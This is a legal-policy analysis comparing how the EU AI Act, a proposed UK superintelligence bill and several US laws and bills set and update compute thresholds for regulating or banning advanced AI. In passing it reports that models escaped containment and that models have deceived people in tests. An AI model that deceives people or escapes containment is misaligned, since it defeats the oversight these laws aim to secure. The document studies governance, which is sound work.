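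Nobody has a comparable power to make the Commission start an amendment. The wording of Article 51(3) is mandatory, though, and governments can sue the Commission for failing to act. Sweden won such a case in 2015, when the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by missing its deadline for a delegated act on hormone-disrupting chemicals. The law in that case set a deadline of December 2013, whereas Article 51(3) sets none. A government that sued over the compute threshold would therefore have to prove that a change had become "necessary", and judges would probably give the Commission a lot of latitude on that.

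The Commission can also change the Act's scope without a delegated act. In July 2025 it published guidelines that use 10^23 FLOP to help decide whether a model is general-purpose, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explains. That number is not in the Act, and Parliament and the Council could not veto it, because guidelines only explain how the Commission interprets the law. A court could reject that interpretation, but few developers will want to litigate it.

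### What the EU treaties allow

These limits come from Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows a law to give the Commission power to supplement or amend "certain non-essential elements" of that law. The law must define the aims, content, scope and duration of the power, and only the legislature can decide the essential elements.

The treaty doesn't define "essential", so the Court of Justice has had to. In 2012 it annulled rules on patrols at the EU's sea borders because they involved political choices that belonged to the legislature. The rules also gave border guards powers that could seriously interfere with people's fundamental rights. The case concerned an older procedure, but the Court applies the same test to delegated acts.

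A change from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would probably pass, because the legislature has already decided that the most capable models should carry extra duties, and the number only helps to identify them. A ban is a harder case. If the Commission lowered a prohibited threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, it would take away the right to do certain research and run certain businesses, which looks much more like a political choice.

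Still, Article 290 doesn't rule out delegated bans. Since 2018 the Commission has been able to add new psychoactive substances to the EU's definition of a drug by delegated act, after a risk assessment by the EU's drugs agency. Member states must then criminalize trafficking in them. The legislature set the test, mainly whether a substance poses severe risks to public health, and the Commission applies it to each new substance. A law that let the Commission lower a prohibited compute threshold would need a similar test, and perhaps a minimum value for the threshold.

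A separate line of cases limits how much discretion the EU can give to bodies other than its main institutions. It began in 1958 with Meroni, an Italian steel company that challenged levies calculated by private bodies in Brussels under a scrap-metal scheme. The Court held that such bodies could be given clearly defined executive powers under strict supervision, but not discretion wide enough to make economic policy.

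The Court has since applied the Meroni rule less strictly. In 2014 it upheld the power of ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, to ban short selling (bets that a share price will fall) in an emergency. The United Kingdom had argued that this power broke the rule, but the judges disagreed because the law spelled out when ESMA could act, whom it had to consult and how long a ban could last.

The Meroni rule doesn't affect the present arrangement much, because the AI Office is part of the Commission and the scientific panel only advises. It would matter more if the EU wanted an independent technical agency to set the threshold for prohibited AI. An agency free to choose any threshold it thought safe would probably have too much discretion under the rule. One that had to follow a formula for algorithmic progress would have a better chance in court, but choosing among the disputed estimates of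 that progress would still be a policy decision.

### Nearly two years of requests

Pressure to update the threshold began before the duties applied. In January 2025 France asked the Commission to revise the threshold and the other criteria by 2 August of that year, according to *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025), published by the regulatory news service MLex. A month later, *Inside the EU's headache to designate AI models 'with systemic risk'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that a search for other criteria had begun. Reinforcement learning (a form of post-training) and more efficient use of compute were already making the threshold a worse guide.

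The August date passed without a change to the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief governments on its plans in September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the classification. The Commission wanted to keep the issue separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules.

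In October 2025 the European Commission (2025) presented six outside studies from the Joint Research Centre, which also informed its guidelines. They cover training compute, high-impact capabilities, safety benchmarks, the reach of a model, and how to tell when a modified model has become a new one. The studies gave the Commission evidence it could use to revise the threshold, but the views in them aren't official policy.

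*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission still hadn't committed to one. Parliament and the Council could then have changed the number themselves, as they were already amending the Act through the Omnibus. They rewrote parts of Article 97 but didn't change the threshold. As of 27 July 2026, the European Commission's online text of *Article 51* still set it at 10^25.

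There was enforcement in the autumn, but no visible progress towards changing the threshold. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes a meeting on 23 November where the experts discussed how to approach cyber risk, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. They had also helped to write questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken out of containment. The account mentions neither a new threshold nor a qualified alert. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an 18 November meeting of the AI Board, where the member states are represented, and doesn't mention the threshold either. Even a delegated act adopted in early December 2026 would normally not take effect until March 2027.

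### Raise it, lower it or replace it

The Act doesn't settle what its compute threshold is for, so it is hard to tell whether the threshold should rise or fall. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models, which suggests that the threshold should rise as those models improve. But Article 51(3) also gives algorithmic improvements as a reason for an update, which suggests lowering it. The Act's definition of systemic risk refers to harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights, and a model that could cause such harm remains dangerous after a more advanced one is released.

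The case for raising it starts with the number of models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites an estimate by Epoch AI for April 2025 and extrapolates from past trends to the end of 2028:

| Training compute | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

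Steady growth between the first figure and the median forecast would give about 65 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2026. This is only an interpolation, but it fits Bertuzzi's April report that tens of models would soon pass the threshold. The paper warns that its forecasts may be too low, because they may omit some models that the duties cover.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. In April 2025, the higher threshold would have cut the list from about 30 models to two. But on the same assumption of steady growth, the list would return to about 30 models by the end of 2027.

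A higher threshold would also free some capable models from automatic duties, because a small new model can match an older one that was above the threshold. The Commission could still designate such a model, but it would first have to notice the model and collect evidence. A lower threshold would instead require the developer to notify the Commission, but a threshold low enough to catch every worrying small model would also catch many harmless ones.

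Others object to using compute as the measure. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, describes the use of one-dimensional thresholds as a shift away from technological neutrality, the principle that a law shouldn't favour one technical method over another. If one developer reaches a capability through better post-training and a rival reaches it through a larger training run, only the rival may face the duties. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, accepts compute for now but proposes an alternative test of capabilities. It also acknowledges that benchmarks offer little legal certainty, because models quickly reach the top scores and new benchmarks replace the old ones.

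*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is the best available way to pick out models for further scrutiny, but does not claim that it measures danger precisely. The Act already combines a compute filter with individual designation. The sensible change is probably to raise the compute threshold for the presumption and designate more of the small models that give particular cause for concern. This would depend on the AI Office having enough staff and test results to find them. The Commission could add benchmarks to the compute test by delegated act, but dropping compute entirely would probably require new legislation, since the Commission's power is to "amend" the thresholds and "supplement" the benchmarks.

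### Why the bans stayed with the legislature

Article 5 of the Act also bans some uses of AI outright, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the maximum fine for violating these bans as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum for breaches of the general-purpose model rules.

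Article 97 gives the Commission no power to change this list. Under Article 112, the Commission must assess every year whether the list needs amending, but it can only propose changes, which Parliament and the Council must pass into law. It can, however, adopt delegated acts on its own to add new uses to the list of "high-risk" systems, which are legal but closely regulated.

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025 to simplify the AI Act and cut compliance costs, according to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*. Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and both signed it on 8 July. The final law bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans seem to have come from the negotiations rather than the Commission's proposal, since Mondaq's *EU AI Act Update* describes them as part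 of the provisional agreement. Under the delegated-act procedure, Parliament and the Council couldn't have added anything.

The process took 231 days from proposal to signature, or about seven and a half months, and the bans apply from 2 December 2026. A delegated act could take slightly longer if the Commission spent two months preparing it and Parliament then used the full six months to consider it. But the bans passed unusually fast for ordinary legislation, because lawmakers had to finish by August to stop expensive duties for high-risk systems from beginning. The AI Act itself took more than three years. Still, the EU can pass a ban quickly when its institutions agree that they need one, and a faster procedure helps only if the Commission uses it.

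The new bans can also keep up with technology without being amended. A company may not market a system that foreseeably produces such images unless the system has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council explain that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce it. The legal standard therefore rises as safeguards improve. But a company can't check its compliance against a number, and may learn whether it complies only from a regulator or a court. According to the recitals, developers may still build the technical ability to generate images. The ban covers sale and use, whereas the draft superintelligence treaties would ban training.

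EU law does not require every prohibition to stay with the legislature, since the rules on psychoactive drugs are an exception. Article 5 differs partly because its bans are moral and political judgements expressed in words, with no technical figure for an expert to update. A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would contain such a figure, so its drafters could keep the decision to ban in the statute and let the Commission adjust the number within set limits.

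*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a global pause on advanced AI and cites the EU's delegated acts as a way to keep its thresholds current without full approval from Parliament. It does not mention that the EU uses this procedure for a threshold that triggers duties, not a ban. Nobody has tested whether Parliament and the Council would give the Commission the same freedom to change a threshold above which companies may not train a model.

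### Predictability and the cost of an old number

Developers have some reason to prefer a fixed threshold, because it lets them plan training runs and budget for compliance. A company just below 10^25 FLOP doesn't have to worry that an amendment will soon require it to give the Commission a risk assessment. The three-month objection period gives developers some warning of a change, but a large training run can last longer than that. The Commission could solve this by delaying the date a new threshold takes effect, or by applying it only to runs that begin after publication.

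The EU's fixed number provides less certainty than it seems to. The Commission may still designate a developer below it or exempt one above it. It has also been public knowledge since early 2025 that governments want the number changed, but the timing and the new number are unknown. A company planning a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP for 2027 can't tell whether the presumption will still apply to it. The Commission has not published a review date, and doing so would help that company plan.

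Delay in updating the 10^25 FLOP threshold is tolerable because the threshold only triggers regulatory duties. If a dangerous model falls below it, the Commission can designate that model later and impose duties on its provider. Later designation could not make up for an outdated prohibition threshold, because the model it was meant to prevent would already exist.

Predictability also matters more under a ban, since a developer caught by a lowered threshold would lose the whole project rather than have to write a risk assessment. Drafters who borrowed Article 97 would therefore want starting dates for new thresholds and protection for training runs already under way, unless the danger was immediate. They would also need to fix the part of the EU system that has worked worst, the Commission's sole control over when to begin a revision. A law could require the Commission, every six months,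 either to adopt a new threshold or to publish its reasons for keeping the old one. Governments could then take the Commission to court if it missed the deadline, as Sweden did.

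## The UK superintelligence bill: a criminal ban completed by ministerial regulations

A bill introduced in the UK Parliament in September 2026 would make developing superintelligence a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The Home Secretary could then extend the ban to new kinds of research by regulation, whereas EU lawmakers kept the AI Act's outright bans under their own control.

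### A private member's bill

The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, and its *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, with helping to write it. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, also wrote the 2023 treaty draft with the yearly conference in Geneva. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher argue briefly for a new law. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support it.

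He has not done so, and private members' bills rarely pass without government support. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers were considering narrower measures against national security risks. The bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, was due on 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described the bill as unlikely to get much further.

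An MP can introduce a Ten Minute Rule bill with little more than a title and supply the text later. ControlAI had a full 42-clause draft by May, and according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), it published the proposed bill the day before Sobel introduced it. The definition of superintelligence in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, from September, has "capability" where the May draft has "capabilities", but is otherwise identical. This doesn't change the substance of the definition, though other clauses may have changed more.

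The May draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage UK security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Unlike Miotti's treaty, the draft sets no compute threshold. Nobody can measure in advance whether a planned system would meet this definition, so the draft also controls three kinds of "precursor", which the Home Secretary lists in regulations.

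### Three lists and two procedures

A precursor resource is a measurable input that is essential to developing superintelligence. The Home Secretary must list compute, which here means the capacity of specialised AI hardware, and may add other resources.

A precursor skill is an ability that suggests a system is getting close to superintelligence. The first four are breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A system counts as having one of these skills only if it can use the skill without meaningful human direction.

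A precursor accelerant is a research objective that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The first is automated AI research, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work of improving AI. A laboratory's research can fall outside this description if a person specifies or approves the work before each material stage.

UK ministers make most regulations as statutory instruments, which Parliament checks in one of two ways. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses normally have to approve a draft before the minister can make it law. Under the negative procedure, the minister makes the regulation first, and it stands unless either House annuls it within 40 days, not counting long recesses. By convention, ministers leave at least 21 days between laying a negative instrument before Parliament and bringing it into force. Parliament can't normally amend either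 kind, and it very rarely rejects them. The Commons last annulled an instrument in 1979 and the Lords in 2000.

| Change by the Home Secretary | Parliament's role | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Add a resource | Negative | Designated suppliers must record who receives it |
| Add a skill | Affirmative | Developers must take precautions against improving it |
| Add an accelerant | Affirmative, apart from a drafting error | Pursuing it becomes a crime, with up to life imprisonment |
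| Set precautions and evidence thresholds | Negative | Breaking the precautions becomes a crime, with a fine |

The drafting error affects the most serious of these powers. Clause 6(4) lets the Home Secretary add accelerants, but clause 6(5) requires affirmative approval only for regulations "under subsection (5)", which gives no power to make regulations. Clause 39 applies the negative procedure wherever the draft doesn't provide otherwise, so on a literal reading, regulations creating a new crime with a life sentence would stand unless Parliament annulled them.

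ControlAI clearly meant the opposite. A sentence that should have been a separate subsection appears as paragraph (c) of clause 6(1), so every later subsection is numbered one too low. The House of Lords confirmed in *Inco Europe* (2000) that courts can correct obvious drafting errors in a statute, and a court would probably correct this one. It would be simpler for MPs to fix the numbering.

Even if the numbering were corrected, the first entries would still fall under the negative procedure, because the affirmative rule covers only additions. That matters less, since Parliament would have named those entries in the Act. Clause 14, which bans work on accelerants, would have no effect until the Home Secretary listed the first accelerant, and the draft sets no deadline for doing so.

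### What a new entry would make criminal

Clause 14 makes it an offence to intentionally engage in activities that fit the description of an accelerant. An individual could get life imprisonment. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would have to order forfeiture of relevant models, code and hardware.

For example, the Home Secretary might list research into training methods that need much less compute. That would fit the purpose of the list, since such methods let developers get around any limit on chips. But a university researcher who had lawfully published such research for years would commit a serious crime by continuing, because the draft has no exception for academic research.

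Adding a skill to the list can also widen, less directly, the range of activities punishable by a life sentence. Clause 7 bans activities designed to develop superintelligence "or facilitate" its development, including those designed to produce a "material improvement" in a listed skill. A company that trained a model to break into computer systems to find weaknesses in its own network might break this ban, and its good intentions would not be a defence.

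Developers can also commit the offence recklessly. If their work has materially improved a listed skill, clause 8 presumes that there was a substantial risk. The prosecution would still have to show that the developers failed to consider that risk properly, or went ahead when a reasonable person wouldn't have.

### Evidence thresholds and six-month reviews

Clause 13 is the closest the draft comes to a numerical threshold. The Home Secretary must prescribe precautions against material improvements in the listed skills, including filtering training data and not rewarding the model for dangerous behaviour. The same regulations may set "evaluation methods, thresholds or indicators" that count as evidence, but not conclusive evidence, of a material improvement. A score above the threshold would therefore help a prosecutor but not prove the offence by itself, and a developer whose model scored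 below it could still be guilty.

An improvement is material under clause 13 if someone with relevant expertise would consider it a meaningful increase in the skill. This definition applies only to clause 13, but clauses 7 and 8, which carry the life sentence, use the same words without defining them. A court would probably borrow the definition. It might also give weight to the thresholds, in which case a number that Parliament had never voted on could contribute to a conviction under clause 7 or 8.

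Before making these regulations, the Home Secretary must lay a "precautionary assessment" before Parliament. It must describe the threats, explain how each precaution reduces them, and give evidence that the precautions are adequate but no stricter than necessary. The Home Secretary must review it at least every six months. On this point the British draft is better than the EU's Article 51, which sets no interval for reviewing its compute threshold.

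However, the six-month deadline applies to the assessment, not the regulations, which the Home Secretary must only "keep under review". The Home Secretary could therefore update the assessment twice a year and still leave an outdated threshold in place. The draft also doesn't require such an assessment before the Home Secretary adds an accelerant, although that decision has much more serious consequences.

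### Emergency directions

The Home Secretary could act much faster against a single developer by issuing an emergency direction under clause 29. The direction could require a company to stop an activity if the Home Secretary reasonably believes that one of its systems has a listed skill at, or approaching, a level that poses a material risk to national security. The company need not have broken any rule. An individual who disobeyed the direction could go to prison for up to two years.

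A direction lasts at most six months, but the Home Secretary can renew it any number of times after reviewing it and giving Parliament a statement of reasons. Parliament never votes on it. Under the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, an emergency change lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it. A British direction would continue for as long as the Home Secretary remained convinced it was needed, subject to challenge in the courts.

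These directions don't change the general rule, so a rival with a similar system could carry on until it received its own direction. They are still fairer to the recipient than a new general offence, because each direction must state its grounds, the activity it covers and how long it lasts, and the recipient commits an offence only by disobeying an order it has already read.

### A minister without a drugs council

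The draft creates no independent technical body. Clause 31 lets the Home Secretary delegate enforcement to a public authority, but not the power to change the lists. Clause 13 requires the Home Secretary to consider the best available scientific evidence, but no clause requires the Home Secretary to consult anyone before changing the lists. Officials would no doubt consult the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, but the law wouldn't require them to do so or to publish its advice.

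The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 gives ministers a similar power with more safeguards. It sorts drugs into three classes, and supplying a Class A drug carries up to life imprisonment. Adding a drug to Class A creates a crime as serious as those in ControlAI's draft. Ministers can do this by secondary legislation, but the Home Secretary must first consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, a standing body of experts, and both Houses must approve the order. The council must also keep drug misuse under review, so it can recommend a change before any minister asks.

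This system can work quickly. On 29 March 2010, the council recommended a ban on mephedrone, a stimulant then sold openly. The ban took effect eighteen days later, on 16 April.

In 2011, Parliament added temporary class drug orders for urgent cases. The Home Secretary must still get the council's advice, though in an emergency the chair can give it alone. The order takes effect at once, lapses after 40 days unless both Houses approve it, and lasts no more than a year, which gives the council time to assess the drug. Supplying the drug is an offence while the order is in force, but possessing a small amount for personal use is not. ControlAI's draft has no equivalent for accelerants. A temporary listing could stop new projects while experts examined the evidence, without exposing everyone already in the field to a life sentence.

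The council's advice doesn't bind ministers. In January 2009 the government moved cannabis from Class C to Class B against the council's recommendation, and a month later it refused to move ecstasy down from Class A. The council's chair, the pharmacologist David Nutt, criticised the cannabis decision in a lecture and argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than LSD, ecstasy or cannabis. Alan Johnson, then Home Secretary, dismissed him on 30 October 2009, saying he couldn't both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Five other members resigned within two weeks.

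The dismissal showed that a duty to consult gives experts little protection. The government responded in 2010 with principles stating that advisers should be free to publish and that ministers should publicly explain why they reject advice. But even in 2009, the public could compare the council's advice with the government's decision, and removing the council's chair damaged Johnson politically. Under ControlAI's draft, a Home Secretary who expected unwelcome advice could choose not to ask for it.

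The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has since proposed something closer to the drugs model. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) called for legislation on AI safety in November. As the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains, ministers would decide what risks are acceptable, the AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules and could pause high-risk training.

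The government may also be moving in that direction, though so far without a ban. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that the institute would publish details of new international standards for the G20 to discuss.

### Can developers know what is a crime?

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids states from convicting people of acts that weren't crimes when they committed them, or imposing a heavier penalty than the law allowed at the time. Governments can't suspend this rule even in a national emergency. The European Court of Human Rights has also interpreted it to require that criminal law be foreseeable, meaning that people must be able to tell from the law, with legal advice if necessary, what could make them criminally liable.

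Critics of the bill could argue that "material improvement" fails this requirement. A developer may not know until after training whether experts will call an improvement meaningful, and experts may disagree.

The courts tolerate considerable vagueness, though. In *Cantoni v France* (1996), a supermarket manager was convicted of selling medicines without a pharmacist's licence, although French courts disagreed about which products counted as medicines. The European Court found no violation, partly because it expects professionals to take special care over the legal risks of their work. In *Misra* (2004), the English Court of Appeal upheld the offence of gross negligence manslaughter, which leaves the jury to decide whether a doctor's negligence was bad enough to be criminal. AI companies employ both lawyers and evaluation specialists, so judges would probably expect them to cope with a vague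 offence too.

Article 7 also allows Parliament to leave part of an offence to be defined in other rules. In a 2020 advisory opinion for Armenia, the European Court accepted that a criminal law may refer to other rules to complete an offence, as long as people can tell from reading both together what conduct is criminal, and the other rules don't widen the offence beyond the limits in the main law. The Home Secretary could therefore list new accelerants, but only if they are objectives that fit the description in clause 6.

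A defendant could also challenge a listing at trial. *Boddington* (1998) established that people accused of breaking secondary legislation can usually argue that it is invalid. If the Home Secretary had listed a research objective with no real connection to superintelligence, the court could acquit. A list in the Act itself would be harder to challenge, because courts can't set aside an Act of Parliament in this way. But few researchers would risk a life sentence to test a listing. Most would stop working on anything near the boundary, including some research that the law permits.

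The foreseeability objection therefore probably wouldn't defeat the bill in court. It is stronger as a criticism of the policy, because a law can satisfy Article 7 and still give honest developers too little guidance.

### A training run under way

Article 7's rule against retroactive offences protects a developer for work already done, but gives no right to finish a project that becomes illegal halfway through. Under clause 15, a person commits the offence on each day they continue a banned activity. If the Home Secretary listed a new accelerant from 1 June, work done in May would stay lawful, but continuing it on 1 June would be a crime.

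A statute that banned training above a compute threshold would also have to say whether compute used before a change in the threshold counts toward the new limit. In the earlier example, a lawful run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP is halfway done when the threshold drops to 5 × 10^23. If the law counts all compute since training began, the developer can use only another 10^23 FLOP before having to stop. If it counts only compute used after the change, the developer can use another 5 × 10^23, which is enough to finish the run. Had the run been three-quarters complete, the first method would have put it over the new threshold immediately, and any further training would be a crime.

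ControlAI's draft doesn't deal with runs already under way when the rules change. Clause 13 protects a developer who has a "reasonable excuse" for missing a precaution, which might cover a run that began under older rules, but clause 14 has no such exception. Employees have a defence under clause 22 if they can show that they didn't intend to take part in anything that might be an offence, couldn't reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A researcher who had read the new regulation could hardly meet the second condition.

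The draft requires the Home Secretary to set up a self-reporting scheme for accidents, which could help a developer who discovers an unexpected skill in a half-trained model. But the Act would take effect three months after it passed, while the Home Secretary would have six months to create the scheme. For up to three months, a developer who made an honest report could have no protection from prosecution.

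### Notice, criteria and numbers

The obvious remedy is to give developers notice. With three months' warning, they could finish or redesign their projects, but they would also know how long they had to start new ones. A facility with 1,000 H100 chips takes about twelve days to train a model with 10^24 FLOP, so it could complete seven such models before the ban began.

A transition rule avoids this rush by treating new and existing projects differently. The UK did something similar when it added the XL Bully to its list of banned dogs in 2023. Breeding and selling the dogs in England and Wales became illegal on 31 December, while existing owners had until the end of January to apply for permission to keep theirs. An AI law could ban new runs from the day a regulation took effect and let developers apply to finish runs they had already registered. Developers can usually save a partly trained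 model and resume later, so a short pause would waste time on expensive chips but wouldn't destroy their work.

The transition rule would not suit every case. If tests showed that a half-trained model could help someone make a biological weapon, letting the developer finish training it would defeat the purpose of the ban. The Home Secretary could then use an emergency direction to stop that run, and the rule could still protect other developers.

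Published criteria would help developers anticipate a change. Clause 6 already has a general test for accelerants, but the Home Secretary could apply it without giving reasons. The simplest improvement would be to require a precautionary assessment for new accelerants as well as for precautions, and published advice from an independent body. Some evidence would have to stay secret, since a detailed account of a threat can help an attacker, but the description of the banned activity would have to be public so that people can read the law they must obey.

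A numerical threshold would give developers the clearest guidance if staying below it protected them from liability. Under clause 13 a threshold is only evidence, so a developer below it could still be liable. Parliament could instead make it a safe harbour, so that a developer using less than a stated amount of compute would commit no offence under clauses 7 or 14 unless it intended to build superintelligence. Compute would suit this purpose better than test scores, which developers learn only after training.

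Algorithmic progress would make a fixed safe harbour more dangerous each year, so the Home Secretary would have to keep lowering its threshold. The six-month review in clause 13 would be frequent enough, but it would have to cover the threshold, and the Home Secretary would have to publish a decision each time.

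## United States: when an agency may change a threshold and when only a legislature can

A US agency could probably lower a criminal compute threshold on its own if Congress had clearly told it when and why to do so. But Congress couldn't keep a veto over the new threshold like the European Parliament's, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that one chamber can't overturn an agency's decision by its own vote. American lawmakers have been more cautious than the courts require. Two instruments allowed an agency to change a threshold, but neither is in force, and most of the later laws and bills leave the threshold to a legislature.

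### Two powers that never changed a number

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data. These thresholds would apply only until the Secretary of Commerce replaced them. The order told the Secretary to define the technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence.

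The Secretary could have changed the threshold without Congress, so the pace depended on the rulemaking process, which was slow. The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 that kept the 10^26 figure, but it hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

California's SB 1047 would have given an agency a more durable power. The bill's duties would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. By January 2027, and every year after, the state's Government Operations Agency would have had to update that definition by regulation. An expert body, the nine-member Board of Frontier Models, would have had to approve the regulations before they took effect.

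The agency could have lowered the compute figure but not the $100 million test, which was set in the statute. Any model that cost less than that to train would have remained outside the law, however dangerous it was. Better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the cost of a given ability, so the cost test would have gone out of date in the same way as the compute threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

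### Advice to the legislature

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires developers of frontier models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. The law keeps the 10^26 figure and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it. From 2027 the California Department of Technology must assess each year whether the main definitions need updating, but it can only send recommendations to the legislature.

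If the department recommends a lower threshold on 1 January 2027, the legislature might pass a bill by September, and most new California laws take effect the following January. The compute needed for a given ability would have fallen threefold by then, even at the slowest rate in the first section's table. Lawmakers could act sooner with an urgency statute, but that requires a two-thirds vote in both houses.

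New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses the 10^26 threshold. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and make rules. A general rulemaking power normally lets an agency fill in a statute's details but not rewrite its definitions. New York's highest court took a strict view of this limit in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), when it struck down a smoking ban that a state health council had made without clear guidance from the legislature. The new office would probably lose in court if it tried to lower the threshold under its general rulemaking power.

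The delay matters less in these states than it would under a ban, because both laws use trigger thresholds.

### A rule that needs an act of Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which is before the U.S. Congress. The bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. That wording includes the low-precision formats that Miotti's treaty draft leaves out. Developers that refused to take part, or deployed a model without doing so, would pay at least $1 million a day.

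The Secretary of Energy may propose a rule that replaces the whole definition of the covered systems, so the new definition could rely on test results instead of compute. However, it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Both chambers would have to pass the resolution, and the president would have to sign it unless two-thirds of each chamber overrode a veto.

This adds little to the Secretary's existing ability to propose a change by writing to Congress. The bill sets no deadline for a vote and doesn't protect the resolution from a filibuster, which takes 60 of the 100 senators to end. Congress takes no action on most proposals, and under this bill a new threshold fails if Congress doesn't act. The EU procedure instead lets a new threshold take effect if Parliament and the Council do nothing.

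The Secretary would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it at least yearly, including ways to keep the rules relevant as algorithms improve. Congress would therefore hear regularly that its threshold was becoming outdated. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If the compute needed to produce an equivalent model fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP at the start would take about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP after seven years.

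Legisletter's tracking page for S. 2938 lists two cosponsors and no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025. The idea could still return in a larger package. A draft AI bill from Sen. Blackburn's office has sections on the duty to participate and the evaluation programme, with the same headings as those in S. 2938.

### The Sanders–Casar ban

The federal bill closest to the draft treaties is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill, whose text is public, contains a permanent ban defined in words and a temporary ban defined by compute (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

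The permanent ban covers superintelligence, which the sponsors described more narrowly within three weeks of announcing the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary at the announcement, included AI that could "match or exceed" human abilities across "a broad range" of domains, or that could easily be modified to do so. By 23 September, their press release, reposted by Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, required the AI to exceed human abilities across "most" domains. A system that only equalled people would fall under the first description but not the second. Both also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity, whatever its general ability.

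Another category is harder to define. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. Stan described self-modification as a warning sign, which sounds weaker than a ban. Existing models have deceived people in tests, so a broad reading of "deceive" might cover products already on sale.

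The temporary ban would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before deployment. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) adds that the department could order a dangerous system disconnected, modified or disabled.

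People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets connected with the violation.

An Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board would give the department independent scientific and technical advice. The sponsors' summary lists the department's main tasks, which don't include changing a threshold or the definition of superintelligence. An agency has only the powers Congress gives it, so unless the bill expressly grants that power, Congress would have to amend the Act to change either.

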